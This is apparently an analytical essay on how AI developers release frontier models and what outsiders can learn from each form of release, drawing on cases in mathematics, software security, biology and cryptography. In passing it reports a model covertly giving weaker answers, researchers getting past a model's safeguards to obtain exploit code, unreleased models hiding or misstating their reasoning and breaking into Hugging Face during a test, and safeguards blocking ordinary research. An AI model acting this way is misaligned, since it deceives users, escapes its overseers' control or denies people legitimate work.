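OpenAI refused AGMAI's request to stop, arguing that it had to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop tools for those fields. There is also a safety argument for this testing, since a company that doesn't test a model on hard mathematics could unknowingly release one that can weaken encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI both found weaknesses in encryption while testing unreleased models. AGMAI's request would make outside researchers more important by reducing what the developer knows about its own models, which is a poor way to find out what a model can do.

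AGMAI's objection to unequal access is stronger. It warned that private testing "risks creating a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field" (quoted by Constantin). The mathematician Capucci (2026) summarised AGMAI's view that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models. In late October, OpenAI was delaying another result until its Lean proof was complete and had asked a few scientists to lead the work on it. AGMAI called for the result's immediate release, "with everyone given the same access", in a statement that theHigherGeometer shared.

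Equal access would also provide the comparison missing from all of this evidence. If outside mathematicians had received the model in September, anyone could now compare their findings with the staff's. According to its own summary, OpenAI offered 100,000 academic researchers free use of the most advanced models in ChatGPT. That removes the subscription fee but doesn't close the access gap while the best model remains internal. Scholarly Futures' *Frontier models, transparency and trust* acknowledges that companies have long done important research in private, as at Bell Labs, but points out that unreleased models give their employees a significant advantage.

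Not all mathematicians agreed with AGMAI. The Association for Human Mathematics went further in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), urging mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI altogether and complaining that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson imagined the mathematician G. H. Hardy saying the same to Ramanujan, who sent him pages of strange new identities in 1913. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford admitted that he feared for his job, but argued that mathematicians should protect people's ability to understand the subject, not keep problems unsolved to preserve a familiar way of working.

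### Medicine and the laboratory

Marcus thought the new model might be a real step towards general intelligence, or might owe its success to Lean and artificial training data "in a verifiable domain with no generality whatsoever". The second explanation is probably too pessimistic, since more than half of the results had no complete Lean proof. But he was right that success in mathematics does not show what the model can do in medicine. It also doesn't show that the same testing method would work there.

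Suppose a developer's model proposed 4,000 hypotheses in cell biology, of which 240 (6%) were true. The developer then tested each one in a laboratory experiment that detects 80% of true hypotheses and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones. The experiments would confirm 192 true hypotheses and 188 false ones, so about half of the apparent discoveries would be wrong. The proof checker Lean, by contrast, accepts practically no false proofs of the statement it is given. Testing all 4,000 hypotheses would also take almost eight years if the laboratory could test 20 at a time and each batch took two weeks.

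The developer could have the model rank its hypotheses and test only the top 100. Those tests would take ten weeks, but the model might rank a true and surprising hypothesis 3,000th. An experienced biologist might choose to test it anyway, or might dismiss it for the same reasons the model did. Faster laboratory robots would speed up some experiments, but not the trial of a drug whose effects take a year to appear in patients.

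Some medical abilities are easy to check automatically. A developer can license old patient records, give them to a model, and compare its diagnoses with what doctors eventually found, without any outside doctors using the model. This works only for questions that somebody has already answered, and only if the answers aren't in the training data, so it can't be used to assess a new treatment or advice whose value depends on whether a patient follows it.

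Even within mathematics, the models have done worse at work that a computer cannot check, such as exposition. First Proof's reviewers often found correct proofs unpleasant to read, and AGMAI likewise complained of AI-written proofs full of "wordy reasoning and non-standard terminology". One explanation is that companies can train a model against an automatic checker millions of times, while good judges of exposition are few and slow. If so, models may be weaker in medicine and biology than their performance in mathematics suggests, and developers will find it harder to detect those weaknesses.

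Outside experts are therefore likely to matter more in these fields than in mathematics. They have unpublished results to test a model against, as José Penadés did with phage tails, and they have laboratories and patients. A developer can get much of this through partnerships with a few hospitals and research groups, without releasing the model to everyone. Hiring experts cannot provide all of it, because a hospital doctor who joins the company keeps her knowledge but, after a few months away from the ward, has no new patients to ask the model about.

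## What wide, staged and withheld release each cost

In 2026 developers formed partnerships with small groups of organisations, mostly to prevent misuse rather than to learn more about their models. In April Anthropic gave a model to companies that maintain important software, and OpenAI gave one to companies that do biological research. In June the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. These cases show the drawbacks of each kind of release fairly well, partly because the public and selected organisations sometimes had the same model under different rules.

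### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic found out what Claude Mythos Preview could do to software before deciding how to release it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the weeks before 7 April the company used the model to find thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

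A flaw is only useful to an attacker who can exploit it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about the model's skill at turning flaws into working steps of an attack and joining those steps together. For example, the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine. Anthropic attributed this skill to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. Anthropic noticed the skill without help from outside researchers, but it already watched this field closely.

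Anthropic decided not to sell the model to the public. Instead, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also published a 244-page description of the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never published such a description for a model it was not selling.

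In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic. The company estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing participants by this risk is a sensible way to decide who should repair their software first, but a poor way to find out what a general-purpose model can do, because nearly all of them wanted it for the same task. Some other uses did emerge, as at one partner bank, where the model helped to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

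### What the partners reported

The first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model may not account for all of the increase, because the browser versions differed and Mozilla may have looked harder the second time.

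Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects is more informative because its results include the model's mistakes. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those and confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and 1,094 (62.4%) as serious. The model had therefore overrated about three in ten of the real flaws. Few of the discoveries users announced after earlier releases came with figures like these.

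Fixing flaws was much slower than finding them. Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, 75 had a fix. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to slow down.

The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that almost none of the flaws had a fix, and called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem". He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The low number of fixes has an ordinary explanation, since maintainers usually get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and that period had barely started for most of these flaws. Britain's AISI judged Mythos a step up over earlier models, but it tested whether the model could carry out whole attacks, while Schneier was writing about finding flaws, so they could both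 be right. Anthropic itself said that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws.

His complaint about secrecy has a partial remedy, which Anthropic used in April. For many unrepaired flaws, it published a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters computed from a longer text. Nobody can work out the text from the hash, but once the company publishes the text, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that the company had the text in April. Until then, the hash does not let anyone check the company's claim about the flaw.

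### The same model under two names

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed. When a user asked Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a separate program usually passed the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

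That average doesn't show how unevenly the safeguards affected different users. If 3% of sessions came from biologists and the safeguards rerouted all of them, only 3% of sessions would be affected, but no biologist would ever use the new model. This is roughly what happened at first. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked". In August Anthropic reduced the number of rerouted biology requests by about 85%, which mainly helped people with questions about health or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules were still rerouted, and Anthropic said that the model was not yet usable for professional biology. The public release had therefore left out one of the fields where outside experts have most to contribute.

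Anthropic could still use partnerships to learn what its models could do in biology. Dyno Therapeutics, which develops ways of delivering gene therapies, had unpublished measurements of how genetic changes affected the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Anthropic asked its models to predict them. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. Dyno's private data made it possible to discover this ability without releasing the model first, much as José Penadés's unpublished work on phages had done for Google's co-scientist.

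If someone asked Fable 5 for help with developing advanced AI models, one of its safeguards would make it give a deliberately weaker answer without telling them. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% of their requests would get the weaker answers.

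Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the practice "appalling". Anthropic apologised the next day and said it would make the safeguard visible. A hidden safeguard is worse than a refusal for anyone measuring a model's ability. A researcher who gets a refusal knows to try another model, but one who gets a deliberately poor answer will record that the model can't do the task.

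### Nineteen days without Fable

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known use of US export controls for such a purpose.

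According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past the model's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same material to older models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and eight older models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the test was a good one, because a new model's output is weak evidence of new danger if nobody has tried the same prompt on older models.

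The government lifted the controls on 30 June, a decision that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed, according to Fortune (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that governments should be able to stop unsafe releases, but only under a law with clear and fair procedures.

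The case shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model in an evening, and that such a withdrawal can be crude. The order was about foreigners, but it also cut off Americans and any research that depended on the model.

### Biology at OpenAI, and a delayed GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a model for biology and drug discovery on 16 April. Ticong reported in *GPT-Rosalind* that OpenAI first gave access to business customers in the United States that met security and oversight conditions. OpenAI extended access to eligible organisations in other countries in September.

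TIME magazine examined these restrictions later in April in *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*, available through Jaano Junction. TIME could not establish why OpenAI had restricted GPT-Rosalind in particular. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, told TIME that a cyber threat is easy to measure because one can see whether a model breaks into existing systems. Biological work involves many stages and takes much longer. Steph Batalis of the research centre CSET added that people are known to commit cyberattacks, but there are far fewer biological cases to learn from. So OpenAI was restricting GPT-Rosalind on weaker evidence than Anthropic had for Mythos, though the harm it feared could be worse.

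OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6, this time because the US administration asked it to. The blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* quotes a report that Sam Altman told employees the model would go first to a small group of business customers. The post treats the delay as less worrying than the possibility that a government could use such requests to influence how models describe the world. By September OpenAI preferred to restrict abilities instead of whole models. It planned to release GPT-6 Astra broadly but keep its strongest cybersecurity abilities for trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

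### The cost of releasing widely

Criminals also try new models after a wide release. On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They predicted that hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical services would face a great many attacks as AI made advanced hacking cheaper and more accessible.

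A prediction is weaker evidence than a record of attacks. Restricting access to a model doesn't always keep unauthorised users out. TIME mentioned reports in April that some had already got into Claude Mythos.

The difference between hosted models and published weights matters most after something has gone wrong. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had cut off a Chinese state-sponsored group using its models for cyberattacks. If the group had been running an open-weight model on its own computers, the model's developer could not have cut it off. TIME cited an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by three to seven months, which would put a freely available model as capable as Mythos near the end of 2026. Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months of June.

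On those estimates, restricting a model mostly gains time. That time had some value in software because people could repair flaws, but by late May they had repaired only one in seven of the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Unless repairs speed up, a six-month head start mainly gives defenders a longer list of unrepaired flaws.

### Five ways to end up with a weaker model

Outsiders can fall behind a developer's staff for several reasons, and more than one of them can apply to the same model.

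The developer may never release its best model, and then no amount of money or skill will give outside researchers access to it. This could last, though some people doubt it because AI companies make their money by selling access and their customers expect improvement. A company could keep its largest model and sell smaller ones trained to imitate it, or sell drugs and software made with the large one.

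More often the developer releases the model late. A delay of a few weeks mattered little when each model was only slightly better than the last. At the pace METR measured, outsiders who wait three months are using a model that can handle tasks only about half as long as the newest model can.

Safeguards affect researchers unevenly. Some AI safety researchers found that Fable 5 refused ordinary work, including experiments on tiny models that could not harm anyone, while others did similar work without trouble. The difference may have come from how they worded their requests or from earlier messages in the conversation. An outside researcher who is refused can spend days trying to work out why.

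Price and usage limits are easier to deal with. Once the free credits ran out, Glasswing partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Fable 5 cost less than half as much. Charities and governments could pay such prices for researchers if the developer was willing to sell enough computing time.

Employees can also train a model further on a particular task, which outsiders often can't. This probably matters little to a historian who only wants help with her research, because the developer has already tuned the model for general work. It matters more to someone studying what the model could do at its best, which is why the fuller levels of access proposed for evaluators include further training. Developers may become more willing to offer it, since systems that reduced their need to trust their own employees would also make it safer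 to give outsiders access.

Anthropic chose Project Glasswing partners for the importance of their software, so good security alone would not have got a laboratory in. Nationality can matter more than security or the importance of a partner's software. Batalis told TIME that it is harder to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher outside American institutions. Excluding those researchers is unfair and also reduces what can be learned. Under a rule like the one in June, foreign members of the team behind ProofCouncil, the most successful entrant in First Proof's October round, could not have used the restricted models.

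Companies also gain commercially when only their staff can use the best models, which is one reason AGMAI warned of a two-tier system in mathematics. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, similarly complained about Fable 5, saying that Anthropic was using its top model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Anthropic argued in its defence that helping everyone with such research would also speed up the least careful developers. Both concerns are plausible, and a restriction that slows careless competitors also slows the university researchers who might have checked Anthropic's claims.

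### Weaknesses in encryption that nobody may describe

Two announcements about encryption show how much a company's disclosure depends on the danger of what it has found. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish the details.

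Outsiders could then check the results. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a blog by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains that checking was very easy for HAWK. Anyone could run the attack for a few hours on a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result, which only made an attack faster, was harder to check even with a Lean proof.

In December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm, published no method and gave no exact dates, which left nothing to check. They said the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected,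 and that they would move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027 instead of several years later.

The lack of detail caused some confusion. On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, it joined two other government bodies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the matter was, and that cryptocurrencies fell sharply. The Rupture Brief objected in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails was becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult.

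There is still a good case for withholding the methods. Replacing encryption takes years, and even the name of an algorithm would tell attackers where to point their own models. But the secrecy may not last, because two companies succeeded separately and a third could too. The companies could at least have published a hash of their findings, as Anthropic did with software flaws in April. A hash would give attackers nothing and let others confirm later what each company knew in December.

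These discoveries also count against the view that developers need outsiders to find their models' most important abilities. Cryptography is another field in which companies deliberately test their models, and a working attack is fairly easy to recognise.

### Keeping the best models inside

In November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to go further than trusted access. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described debates at both companies over whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. Other employees wanted to stop training new models. The sources said the newest models were hard to control even in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it.

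Keeping a model private prevents outsiders from misusing it, but doesn't stop it from causing harm while staff use it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before they were released. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

One proposal is to keep the model private but sell products made with it for science, mathematics and business. Customers would benefit from abilities the company already knew about, but they would be much less likely to find new ones. The company would have to decide what each product was for before anyone could use it, and it might not think to make one for restoring organ pipes, for example.

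### Comparing the forms of release

| Form | Fields people try | How soon misuse could follow | Can the developer withdraw it? | Can outsiders publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Those the staff think of | Only after theft or a leak, though the model itself can do harm at once | Yes, immediately | Only about results the company shares |
| Early or trusted access | Those of the people invited | Slowly, unless someone shares an account | Yes, account by account | Often only with permission or after a delay |
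| Public release with safeguards | Nearly all, except blocked subjects | As soon as someone gets past the safeguards | Yes, but everyone's work stops | Yes |
| Open weights | Any, for people with the hardware | As soon as someone removes the safeguards | No | Yes, and others can repeat the work on the same model |

No form of release does best on all four questions, so the choice depends on the ability. Skill at attacking software favours trusted access first and a wider release later, because the developer can test for it, attackers could use it immediately, and the software's owners can use a head start to make repairs. The ability to break cryptography is similar, except that repairs take years, so there is more reason to keep the method secret until people have moved to new systems.

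Wide release makes the most sense for abilities that could do little harm and could turn up in any field, such as reading old handwriting or planning a school timetable. A developer doesn't know which researchers to invite to look for these. Most of mathematics also belongs in this group, apart from cryptography.

Biology is the hardest case because laboratories and hospitals have the knowledge needed to judge a model, but some of their ordinary questions are also ones a person making a weapon would ask. The head-start argument is also weaker, since human bodies can't be patched the way software can. A restriction on virology could therefore last for years, and a programme that admits only a few large American companies would miss a great deal in that time. Broad trusted access, open to small laboratories and to researchers in many countries, seems a better compromise than a public release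 or a short list of partners.

A developer can't release a model one subject at a time, so Anthropic put safeguards around parts of Fable 5 and offered other versions to approved users. By October, Anthropic had three levels of access for security professionals. This approach depends on telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and a cautious system can block many legitimate questions, as happened in Fable 5's first two months.

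People who agree on all of this can still disagree about what to do. They may weigh a small chance of catastrophe differently against the certain loss of some useful research. Someone who expects open models to catch up within months may see restriction as pointless, while someone else might think defenders need those months. They also disagree about who should decide. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told TIME that companies don't get to choose how much pollutant goes into his child's drinking water, and that AI should be no different. Howard was more worried about a few people or groups controlling the strongest models, and a government that decides who may use them would be one of those groups.
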